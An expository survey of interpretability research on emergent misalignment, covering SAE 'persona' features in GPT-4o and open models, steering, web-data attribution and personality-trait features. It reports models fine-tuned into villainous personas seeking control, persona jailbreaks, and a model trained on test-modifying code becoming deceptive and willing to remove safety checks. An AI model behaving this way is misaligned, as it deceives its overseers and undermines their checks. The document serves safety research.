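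Adding feature #10 to the original GPT-4o produced what Wang and colleagues describe as a comically evil character. Its response to the offer of a single wish was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives, and its response to a prompt to design a religion included advice to start early with children. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment by varying amounts. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work that calls #10 the "misaligned persona" feature, reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes also made answers incoherent or cut them short.

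The team's best evidence that feature #10 represents a character, as its name implies, and not just nastiness comes from jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get a chat model to break its rules. Some jailbreaks tell the model to become someone else, such as a career counsellor with no morals. Others keep the Assistant as it is and claim, for instance, that the harmful information is for historical research. The team took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones and had o3-mini mark those that describe a transgressive persona in detail. Feature #10 was most active on these. It is more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more active than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

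The second comparison is evidence that the feature represents a character, since both sets of prompts are attempts to get forbidden content. It isn't conclusive, because persona jailbreaks also tend to describe how cruel and lawless the persona is, and a feature for cruel, lawless talk would also activate on that description. A cleaner control would use detailed prompts to play someone kind, or merely odd.

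### Why sarcasm?

Six of the ten features concern sarcasm or something close to it, which is perhaps the study's least expected result. Feature #89 is active throughout a mock exercise guide that tells readers to crash to the mat and land on their necks, and in a satirical manual for executives who want a hostile workplace. Feature #31 responds more strongly to descriptions of sarcasm, such as a football coach's deadpan praise for a referee, and feature #55 to sarcastic remarks themselves, such as an unpaid designer saying he would be delighted to work for more vague promises of payment. In chat logs, all three are most active when a user tells the model to be sarcastic.

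In web text, confident advice that is plainly terrible is often a joke. When the training data shows an assistant recommending more sauna for nosebleeds, a model that has learned this pattern can account for the advice by representing the assistant as sarcastic.

Wang and colleagues also compared the directions of the ten features. The sarcasm features are more similar to one another than random features are, but they are not duplicates. We would expect this pattern from feature splitting, but also if GPT-4o distinguishes several kinds of sarcasm. The study used only one dictionary, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

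### Why training would strengthen a character

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers and tends to strengthen anything in the model that makes them more probable. Wang and colleagues propose that the personas grow for this reason. The model learned many characters in pretraining, some of whom would give bad advice, and strengthening them is a quick way to fit the data. But this also brings out those characters' views on crime and the human race.

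A toy calculation shows how strong this pull could be. Suppose the model initially assigns 99% probability to writing as a careful expert, who would give an answer as bad as the aspirin advice one time in a thousand, and 1% to writing as a reckless character, who would give one one time in ten. After one bad answer, Bayes' rule makes the two about equally likely, and after a second, the reckless character's probability rises to 99%. Fine-tuning adjusts weights and doesn't literally do this calculation, but it uses the same evidence.

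To test one step of the account directly, the team steered the original GPT-4o with #10 alone and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening this feature therefore makes the model better at predicting wrong advice, which helps explain why fine-tuning on such advice strengthens it.

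It is still unclear why the model doesn't just learn to be bad at one thing. Drake and Eberstadt studied this by training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on the insecure code from the original experiment. When they trained only a small add-on to the weights (a method called LoRA), 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They argue that a model with enough freedom can learn insecure coding as a separate skill, while a model with less freedom falls back on a character it already has. This can't be the full explanation, because training all the weights on bad medical advice gave about 22% misaligned answers, and GPT-4o became broadly misaligned even though Wang and colleagues trained all its weights.

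In the same study, Drake and Eberstadt found some direct evidence of where the misalignment direction comes from. They computed a trait vector for misalignment in one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain unless the direction acquired some of its meaning during pretraining.

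Suppressing the persona during training has had mixed results. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) selected features in Llama-3.1-8B by a procedure much like the one used for GPT-4o, then added a penalty whenever fine-tuning moved them in the harmful direction. This cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six fields, and the model still learned the bad advice it was trained on. But misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. In Qwen, Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from the misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from about 19% to 28%. A persona feature can therefore cause misaligned behaviour in a finished model without being the only way training can produce it.

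### Different features, different misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues used a broader set of 179 prompts to profile each feature and each fine-tuned model, because a single score doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour occurs. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Steering with the sarcasm/satire feature (#31) made it state falsehoods. The feature for sarcasm in fiction (#55) had the strongest effect on how often it gave absurd answers.

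The fine-tuned models differ in similar ways. Those trained on obviously wrong advice give more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and features #31 and #55 are more active in them. Models trained on subtly wrong advice tend to activate the understatement feature instead, which fits answers that dismiss a real danger in a calm, technical tone. The model trained on insecure code misbehaves less overall, but when it does, it is more likely to talk about control or violate someone's privacy.

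No fine-tuned model's profile matches that of any single feature. This fits the idea that a bad character is a mixture of several features, and it is the closest this study comes to evidence for composition. Still, the match between features and behaviour is loose. The comparison of #55 with absurd answers used only one training run per dataset, and the team calls its evidence suggestive and its understanding of the relationship limited. A stronger test would steer the original model with several features at once, in the proportions found in a fine-tuned model, and check whether this reproduces the fine-tuned model's profile.

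*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to play distinct characters. In its tests, on GPT-4o among others, models trained on insecure code gave answers bunched near the top of the rating scale. The original models did not answer like this when they role-played toxic characters. If the misaligned models had simply adopted a villain's role, one would expect the two sets of answers to look more alike. The two accounts could both be true, since a villain persona could take over while the model's ability to play other characters deteriorates.

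### Early warning and re-alignment

In practice, a dataset is more likely to be slightly contaminated than wholly bad. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The misalignment score rose above zero only once bad examples reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Feature #10 was already noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, when the score was still zero.

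Feature #10 also detected a kind of misbehaviour that had not been used to select it. The team trained GPT-4o on code that cheats, for example by modifying the tests meant to check it. This model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. #10 was more active in this model than in one trained on honest code.

Feature #10 barely activated when the team trained GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, even though the resulting models gave some malicious answers. These models were also incoherent, and models trained on good human answers behaved much the same, so the malicious answers probably had a different cause.

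In all these tests the team already knew which feature to watch. To see whether someone without that knowledge could have found it, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts that reveal the misbehaviour. Feature #10 came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor reading through the top hundred would have come across all four, but would still have needed a test for the misbehaviour to show that they cause anything.

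Misalignment of this type is also easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to zero. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5% after 35 steps. These results are what one would expect if fine-tuning had changed which character the model plays rather than rebuilt its knowledge. But the recovery was incomplete. Some misbehaviours on the broader set of prompts had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its feature #10 fell but stayed above its original level.

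Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, after just 40 examples of sound financial advice, but the sound answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Their model and data differ from OpenAI's, so this does not refute the result for GPT-4o, but it shows that a difference in length can be mistaken for a change of character.

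### Features that fall

The original search considered only features that became more active. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most, numbering them #-1, #-2 and so on. It tested whether adding a feature back would repair a misaligned model.

Most of the ten best features respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text. One responds to supportive personal anecdotes and another to strategic recommendations. An exception is #-66, which is active on death notices and expressions of deep remorse. It has no obvious connection to being an assistant, but grief is a very different tone from mockery.

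The feature that fell the most, #-1, was also the best at reversing the misalignment. Adding it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherence below 1%, whereas each of the other features that reversed misalignment made the models less coherent. In web text, #-1 activates on instructional, consumer-oriented writing, which the post likens to ChatGPT's default tone. In chats, it is the most active feature on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The post calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

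Feature #-1 also comes from the base-model SAE, so at least part of the Assistant's manner has a counterpart in how GPT-4o represented ordinary explanatory prose before post-training. This claim is easier to accept than one about the whole persona, because it concerns only a style of writing. GPT-5 summarised the answers given when the feature was strengthened as "clear, neutral, practical advice", and a dishonest writer could use that style too.

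The rising and falling features also behave differently under steering. Adding the toxic persona to a normal model makes it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model helps repair it. Many of the best falling features repair a misaligned model when added, but do little to make a normal model malicious when subtracted. Subtracting #-1 made GPT-4o's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona features drive misalignment, while the helpful ones protect against it.

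Some of this asymmetry may come from how the researchers chose the features. They picked the rising features for their power to cause misalignment and the falling ones for their power to cure it, so each group should be good at the task it was picked for. But the rising features also did well at the other task, while many of the falling ones did not. This may be because adding the toxic persona pushes the model towards a specific malicious character, whereas pushing it away from the Assistant leaves open which character replaces it, and few of the alternatives are malicious.

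The broad pattern does not seem limited to GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that jailbreak and sarcasm features also rise in open models, while refusal and assistant-identity features fall.

### What this search could have missed

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that brought it out, and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the cause of the misbehaviour was likely to be among the most noticeable changes it produced.

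Ranking features by how much their activity rises can also miss the ones that matter most. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model trained on bad health advice. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to the misaligned answer over the aligned one, using an attribution calculation similar to the Claude study's. The top hundred features by this measure included more that could steer misalignment than the top hundred by change in activity.

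The first feature on the list was for long, heated political argument. It raised misalignment by 53%, more than any other feature in either group. The researchers call it "provocative", and its promoted tokens include "outrage", "utterly" and "unacceptable". When they repeated the analysis on a model with an apparently unrelated fault, sometimes endorsing a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, the same feature came first again. A feature for an overheated style, with no particular character attached, can thus cause much of the misbehaviour one might attribute to a villainous persona. This also makes the ten features in the earlier study less likely to be a complete list of the components of misalignment.

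The most basic limit is the fixed dictionary. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, an SAE trained on the base model has no entry for it, and will either leave it out of the reconstruction or describe it as a combination of old features. Wang and colleagues expected little trouble from this after such brief fine-tuning, but they note that longer training might call for other tools, such as *crosscoders*. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from two models together. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out, it computes a single list of feature strengths from both models' activations but gives each feature two directions, one for reconstructing each model. The lengths of these directions show where a feature belongs:

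$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\,\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\,\text{before}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\,\text{after}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, a value near 1 means that only the original model has it, and a value near 0 means that the feature is new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) notes that researchers had often assumed that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what a model already has, but lacked conclusive evidence. The GPT-4o results are consistent with that view but do not test it, because the SAE could not detect features that fine-tuning had created.

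## Four open models: tracing persona features to web documents

Only OpenAI can record GPT-4o's activations, so other researchers have looked for persona features in models with public weights. Arditi and Chen did this in 2025 with two small post-trained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features on both, fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, and looked at which features grew stronger. In Llama, these include a feature for prompts that ask for an evil version of DAN and one for gaslighting and coercive relationships. When Arditi and Chen strengthened the gaslighting feature and asked Llama what it would do as ruler of the world, its answer included a plan to isolate people who disobeyed. Qwen has a feature for fictional villains such as Sauron and another for cruelty. Removing ten such features at a single layer made each model misbehave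 less often.

The researchers were puzzled that fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of these features, though less than fine-tuning on bad advice did. Some of the increase must therefore come from fine-tuning in general, or from the medical questions, rather than from harmful answers.

### Good advice against bad advice

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues removed that part of the rise by comparing two fine-tuned models with each other, rather than one model before and after fine-tuning, as the GPT-4o study did. They used Llama, Qwen and two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each of three fields (medicine, law and security), they trained one copy of a model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers and another on sound answers, both sets written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then subtracted each feature's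 average strength in the soundly trained copy from its average strength in the misaligned copy, which cancels out any change that both kinds of training cause.

To measure misalignment, the team asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Models trained on harmful answers gave between 17% and 35% misaligned answers, depending on the model and the field, while models trained on sound answers gave at most 0.5%.

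The researchers listed the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. Most tracked conversation layout or particular tokens, not character. Using the labels, the researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by hand. They looked for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and harmful content among the features that rose, and for refusal, safety advice and empathy among those that fell.

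### What steering did

Vetter and colleagues used each candidate feature to steer a model trained on sound advice, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, as in the GPT-4o study. About 20% of the candidates (25 of 126) made a model misaligned.

| Model | Candidates | Caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | harmful jailbreak persona (#16410) | 62.1% | 35.0% |
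| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | megalomaniacal declarations (#91914) | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | propagandistic praise (#130649) | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist (#123426) | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Gemma 3's feature #16410 activates on prompts that try to put an assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. When the team strengthened this feature, Gemma called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Steering along this single direction at one layer caused far more misalignment than fine-tuning on thousands of harmful answers. The comparison somewhat favors steering, because the team could strengthen the feature as much as possible while keeping the output coherent, whereas fine-tuning ended when the data ran out.

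In Gemma 2, three features passed 30%, and each produced a different kind of misbehaviour. On the same prompt, one led to declarations of godlike power, another to rules about how men and women should live, and the third to rousing appeals for collective action. Several different features can therefore cause misalignment in Gemma 2, rather than a single "evil" one. But across all four models, most of the features that worked led to talk of power and control that presented ethics as an obstacle.

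As a control, the team steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen with 50 features each, chosen at random from the same lists of risers. Their best rates averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3% for the features chosen by label. Choosing features with suggestive labels clearly helped, but most of those features still had little effect.

Much as in GPT-4o, how far a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. Gemma 2's feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most in all three fields, but steering with it reached only 10% misalignment. The megalomania feature ranked 174th, 74th and 330th in those fields, and steering with it reached 36%.

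How strongly a feature caused misalignment was also a poor predictor of whether subtracting it would help. Subtracting the megalomania feature brought Gemma 2's misalignment below 1% in every field. The gender feature caused almost as much misalignment when added, but subtracting it from the model trained on bad legal advice only lowered the rate from 16.7% to 14.6%. In Gemma 3, by contrast, adding a feature for science fiction about AI and space colonies produced only 4% misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the medical model cut the rate from 35% to 4%. Vetter and colleagues suspect that subtraction works best when the feature matches whatever is driving that model's misbehaviour.

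Strengthening features whose activation had fallen also reduced misalignment. Strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant lowered misalignment in the medical Llama from 23% to under 2%, and strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty had a similar effect in Gemma 2.

### Searching a million web pages

If pretraining gave the models these features, one would like to know which writing was responsible. The developers of the four models have not published their training data. Vetter and colleagues used a substitute, one million web pages from an open pretraining corpus called Dolma 3, spread evenly over 24 topics. They scored every page $y$ for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, using the feature's average strength over the page's tokens,

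$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t f_i(y_t).$$

Because the score is an average, pages that match the feature throughout tend to rank above pages with only one strongly matching word. Scores drop steeply after about the first thousand pages, and the team took those thousand as representative of the feature.

Many of the top pages, often from fan sites, describe villains and other dark characters. Gemma 3's #16410 shows this pattern most clearly. Other pages concern domination: coercive control, submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who present violence as self-defence. People who write about abusive relationships usually condemn the abuser, so these features seem to respond to the subject of domination whichever side the writer is on. They therefore look more like knowledge of what villains do than a villain's point of view.

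The top pages for the sarcasm features share a tone but not a subject. They include mockery and cynical criticism of many subjects, much of it from blogs and opinion posts, and for some features no topic accounts for more than a tenth of the top pages. A developer who wanted to delete the source of such a feature would have no obvious set of pages to remove.

To check that the search had found relevant text, the team fine-tuned each model on the top thousand pages for one of its features and measured whether that feature became more active. Activity rose for 21 of the 23 features, and eight of them rose enough to enter the top 200. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding because the pages were ranked by how strongly they activate the feature. Fine-tuning on random pages in the same way would show how much of the rise any web text produces.

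### Human pages and synthetic answers

The team also tested whether the pages could make a model misaligned. For three features, one each from Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama, they filtered the top 50,000 pages for quality and for content that condones harm. Llama then wrote a question that each page could answer, and the team kept the thousand best pairs. GPT-4o mini removed menus, bylines and other extraneous text from the pages, under instructions to preserve the content and tone.

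These human-written answers did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. More than half of Llama's answers were incoherent under every setting. Tidied pages chosen at random gave similar results, so the villainous content made no visible difference.

GPT-4o mini also wrote a new question and answer based on each page, keeping its themes and dark tone. After fine-tuning on a thousand of these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% incoherent. The pairs also caused misalignment across models. Gemma 2 gave 10.8% misaligned answers after fine-tuning on pairs made from the pages for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona.

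Some of this misalignment comes from the synthetic format alone, because pairs seeded from random pages also caused some. Under the same settings, the misalignment rate in Gemma 3 was 4.0% with random pages and 10.4% with the selected pages. In Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%. Across the four settings that the team could compare directly, 45 of 1,920 answers (2.3%) were misaligned after training on pairs from random pages, compared with 50 of 960 (5.2%) for the selected pages. The difference in odds is statistically significant, but only one of the four comparisons is significant by itself. Vetter and colleagues also caution that each rate comes from a single training run and the same eight questions.

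Another weakness of the comparison is that the selected pages had to activate the feature and pass a filter that kept harmful content, whereas the random pages apparently had to do neither. Pages chosen for harmful content alone might have done just as well, so the result shows that the pages' content matters, but not that the feature was needed to find them.

### Why the human pages failed

Training on the human-written answers had made GPT-4o both incoherent and somewhat malicious. Both problems shrank when Wang and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite the answers, often so lightly that the changes were hard to spot. They suggest that training on text unlike a model's own output disrupts the model, especially after reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, the human pages in the later study disrupted the models before they could learn anything about villains from them. The failure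 would then reveal little about whether human writing contains the necessary content, and Wang and colleagues leave open that more malicious human data could cause true emergent misalignment.

The question-and-answer format may matter separately from the wording. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the content of several datasets the same and changed only its form. For example, they turned bad medical advice about donating blood into a Python function that returns the same advice. Models trained on advice became more misaligned than models trained on code, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Vetter and colleagues could not separate format from wording, because their tidied pages still read like web pages. To separate the two, people would have to write the same material as direct answers to questions.

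Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona the model formed in pre-training to the assistant role, which would explain the whole pattern. A web page about a tyrant activates the model's knowledge of tyrants but doesn't train it to answer users like one. A synthetic pair puts the tyrant's attitudes in the assistant's turn, so a thousand short examples can be enough to bind the persona to that role.

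This fits the persona selection model, and it explains why pairs made for one model work in another trained on similar text. But a model could also learn this behavior by ordinary imitation, since the synthetic pairs are examples of an assistant giving dark answers to natural questions. The test questions are fairly close to the training material, since one asks what the model would do as ruler of the world and many of the pages concern domination. The binding account would be more convincing if training on some of a persona's traits also produced its other traits. For example, one could train on pairs about a tyrant's cruelty, then check for a trait that the model associates with tyrants but that appears in none of the pairs.

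### What the search says about origin

The steering results show that the features exist before fine-tuning on bad advice, but not that they exist before post-training, because all four models were already chat assistants. Feature #16410, for example, responds to attempts to break an assistant's rules. Developers train assistants to resist such attempts, so post-training could have created or reshaped this feature. The SAE for GPT-4o provided stronger evidence that features exist before post-training, because OpenAI trained it on the base model.

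The later study reused Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen. About 30% of the text used to train these SAEs was chat, and a small part was insecure code and bad medical advice. When Arditi and Chen trained an SAE for Llama on pretraining text alone, they found noticeably fewer features related to misalignment. An SAE tends to learn directions that are common in its training text, so the choice of text affects how many such features it finds. The result therefore doesn't show that the missing features came from post-training.

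The web search cannot show that these pages produced the features. Nobody knows whether the four models were trained on any of them, although their training data probably resembles these pages. The larger problem is that a feature's top pages show what it responds to now, and even a feature that formed last week would have top pages. Showing that certain documents produced a feature would require adding or removing them during pretraining, which was beyond the team's budget. Even changing the pretraining data might not prevent the misbehaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that four models with different pretraining data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

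### Losing the ability to play a character

All of this assumes that a misaligned model has taken on a different character. Costa and Vicente argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that it has also become worse at playing characters in general. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models to answer a 30-item questionnaire about moral values in each of 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each model rated every item from 0 to 5, ten times per role.

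After training on insecure code, the models gave extreme answers much more often. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of cases originally, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers also became erratic. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of role and item, repeated answers differed by at least four points, compared with two combinations after secure code and none originally. A personality questionnaire gave similar results. A loss of general ability does not seem to explain this, since the models showed no detectable loss on a test of knowledge, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without error.

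The spread between characters' average answers grew by 70% on average, which makes "collapse" a slightly awkward word for what happened. The spread should have shrunk if the models could no longer tell characters apart. Costa and Vicente attribute the growth to polarisation. A character who would have answered 2 now answers 0, and one who would have answered 3 now answers 5, so the answers differ more but are less nuanced. The consistency of repeated answers fell by 75%, though most of that loss is not specific to bad data, because secure code also caused a 60% drop. In the version presented at ICML 2026, which used a slightly different set of models, spread grew by 55% and consistency fell by 65%.

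Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the Qwen models, with 235 billion parameters. They recorded its activations on 1,000 persona descriptions and computed the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one direction has a variance of 7 and the other three have a variance of 1, the ratio falls to $100/52 \approx 1.9$. Moving every persona by the same amount towards something evil would leave the ratio unchanged, so a fall is evidence of more than a uniform shift. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop did not occur with secure code. In most other layers the difference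 was small and uneven, and there was only one training run of each kind.

The steering experiments show that misalignment can occur without a collapse. Adding feature #16410 to Gemma 3 does not damage the weights that might store other characters, yet it produces a villain who is coherent more than 90% of the time. To test whether fine-tuning on bad data normally causes a collapse as well, one could train on such data with a penalty for changing how the model plays other roles.

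Li and colleagues object to the persona account on different grounds. They used the activations of the model before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 prompts lay to the average of the training data. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model that had simply been told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. If fine-tuning installed a general villain persona, one would expect harmful answers regardless of distance.

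The correlations behind that average vary widely, however. With an evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. A persona might also depend on context, appearing mainly in conversations similar to those that brought it out. The finding is evidence against a wholesale change of character, but the steering results don't require one.

Their other evidence is harder to fit with one shared persona. In the open model Olmo 3.1, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Different kinds of bad data may bring out different personas, which would be consistent with the several routes in Gemma 2.

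### How much the measurements can bear

The dispute over personas relies heavily on small differences in misalignment rates. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a position paper about research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) examine how trustworthy such rates are. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. The misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

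With the most stable scoring method, 5.9% of the coherent answers from this model were misaligned. Training on harmless answers that kept mentioning manure and stool samples produced 4.5%. Odd data can therefore cause a little misalignment even when it contains no villains, perhaps by weakening safety training or by confusing the model. These figures are close to the 4% that synthetic pairs from random pages produced in Gemma 3. The 10.4% for the selected pages is higher, but it comes from a different model and a single run, so it is unclear how much of it is due to villainous content.

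Feature labels may also be inaccurate. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception detectors on false statements that were not meant to deceive, such as sarcasm, answers in a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor reciting a liar's line. Both detectors flagged at least 87% of these as deceptive. The detectors were not SAE features, but a feature labelled "deception" or "manipulation" could also activate on such statements. The accounts of abuse among the top web pages suggest that some of these features do respond to deception or manipulation as a topic.

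Gupta and colleagues think researchers can keep using words like "deception", but ask them to match their claims to the evidence. They distinguish between describing a model's behavior, showing its effects, and showing its causes. They consider the objection that waiting for proof can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They reply that early evidence can justify monitoring and further tests, as long as nobody presents it as settled.

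To support a causal claim, they ask for an intervention with a predictable effect and for controls that rule out general damage. The steering experiments meet much of this standard. After training on sound advice, Gemma 3 gave no misaligned answers, but when the team added feature #16410, 62% of its answers were misaligned. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of judge or threshold.

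## The Big Five: searching for features of standard personality traits

Researchers found most of the villain and sarcasm features while trying to explain misbehaviour. A search can also start from the *Big Five*, a standard set of traits that psychologists use to describe ordinary people: extraversion ("I am the life of the party"), agreeableness ("I sympathize with others' feelings"), conscientiousness ("I pay attention to details"), neuroticism ("I get stressed out easily") and openness ("I have a vivid imagination"). These statements come from a 50-item questionnaire that Frising and Balcells (2025) gave to a language model in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. People rate how far they agree with each one, and some statements, such as "I don't talk a lot", count in reverse.

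### Where the five traits come from

Psychologists did not deduce these traits from a theory of the mind. They asked many people to rate themselves or others on trait words and questionnaire statements, then used *factor analysis* to find a small number of quantities that would account for which ratings rise and fall together. The method assumes that a person's answer to statement $j$ is roughly

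$$y_j = a_{j1}\,g_1 + a_{j2}\,g_2 + \dots + a_{j5}\,g_5 + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $g_1$ to $g_5$ are the person's positions on the five factors, the *loading* $a_{jk}$ says how much factor $k$ matters to this statement, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever is peculiar to the statement. If two statements depend only on extraversion, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the answers to them will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Psychologists observe the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. Five factors do this job well enough to have become the usual choice, though rival schemes exist, such as HEXACO, which has six.

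The Big Five factors summarise differences between people. Similarly, a factor analysis of cars would probably find a factor on which engine power, top speed and price all load highly, even though no car has a part that corresponds to it.

A language model might have one feature for extraversion, because a character who is the life of the party probably also starts conversations, and a shared feature would help predict both. Or it might have separate features for party-going, talkativeness and assertiveness, which tend to be active together because human writers describe people who have all three. The model's questionnaire answers could look the same in both cases.

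### One feature per trait

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for single features that control each trait. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further to reason in writing. They used published SAEs that cover the residual stream at every layer.

The search began with pairs of sentences that describe opposite reactions to the same situation. On a karaoke night, for example, one speaker picks upbeat songs and urges others to join in, while the other watches and sings a little. A larger language model wrote 500 pairs per trait, based on the trait's six *facets*, the narrower traits into which a standard questionnaire divides it. Because the sentences in a pair share a situation and a grammatical structure, features for karaoke or the first person should be active about equally often in both.

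For every feature $i$, the team then counted the sentences in which it was active on at least one token, and computed

$$D_i = \big|\,P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{high}) - P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{low})\,\big| .$$

A feature remained a candidate if its two counts differed by more than 80 sentences out of 500 and it was active in more than a fifth of the sentences on at least one side.

For the last filter, the team steered the model with each candidate feature while it answered six open questions, such as how it would behave if someone needed help. Steering strengths ranged from minus five to plus five times the feature's maximum. The team kept a feature if the answers stayed coherent and moved steadily from one pole of the trait to the other. This filter removed most candidates. In a check on 723 candidates, three psychologists agreed that 138 (19%) worked. The language model judge accepted 286, but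 the psychologists had accepted only 103 of these, so the team had a psychologist review the judge's verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues present one feature per trait and test each with TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test for language models. The score is the percentage of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait. The table also gives the scores from prompting the model to show more or less of the trait.

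| Trait | Layer | No steering | Feature down / up | Prompt down / up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9 | 71% | 63% / 78% | 61% / 76% |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | 87% | 83% / 90% | 82% / 86% |
| Extraversion | 13 | 45% | 40% / 66% | 21% / 57% |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 21% | 10% / 44% | 13% / 22% |
| Openness | 6 | 52% | 52% / 54% | 40% / 62% |

Every feature moved its trait in both directions, though the openness feature barely did. Steering had little effect on fluency, which the study measured as the share of valid answers: 94% to 99% with steering, compared with 96% to 98% without. However, answering a multiple-choice question is a weak test of fluency. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that even the usual checks on free text, for loops and abnormal length, can miss damage when the variety of the model's vocabulary has fallen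 to a third of normal.

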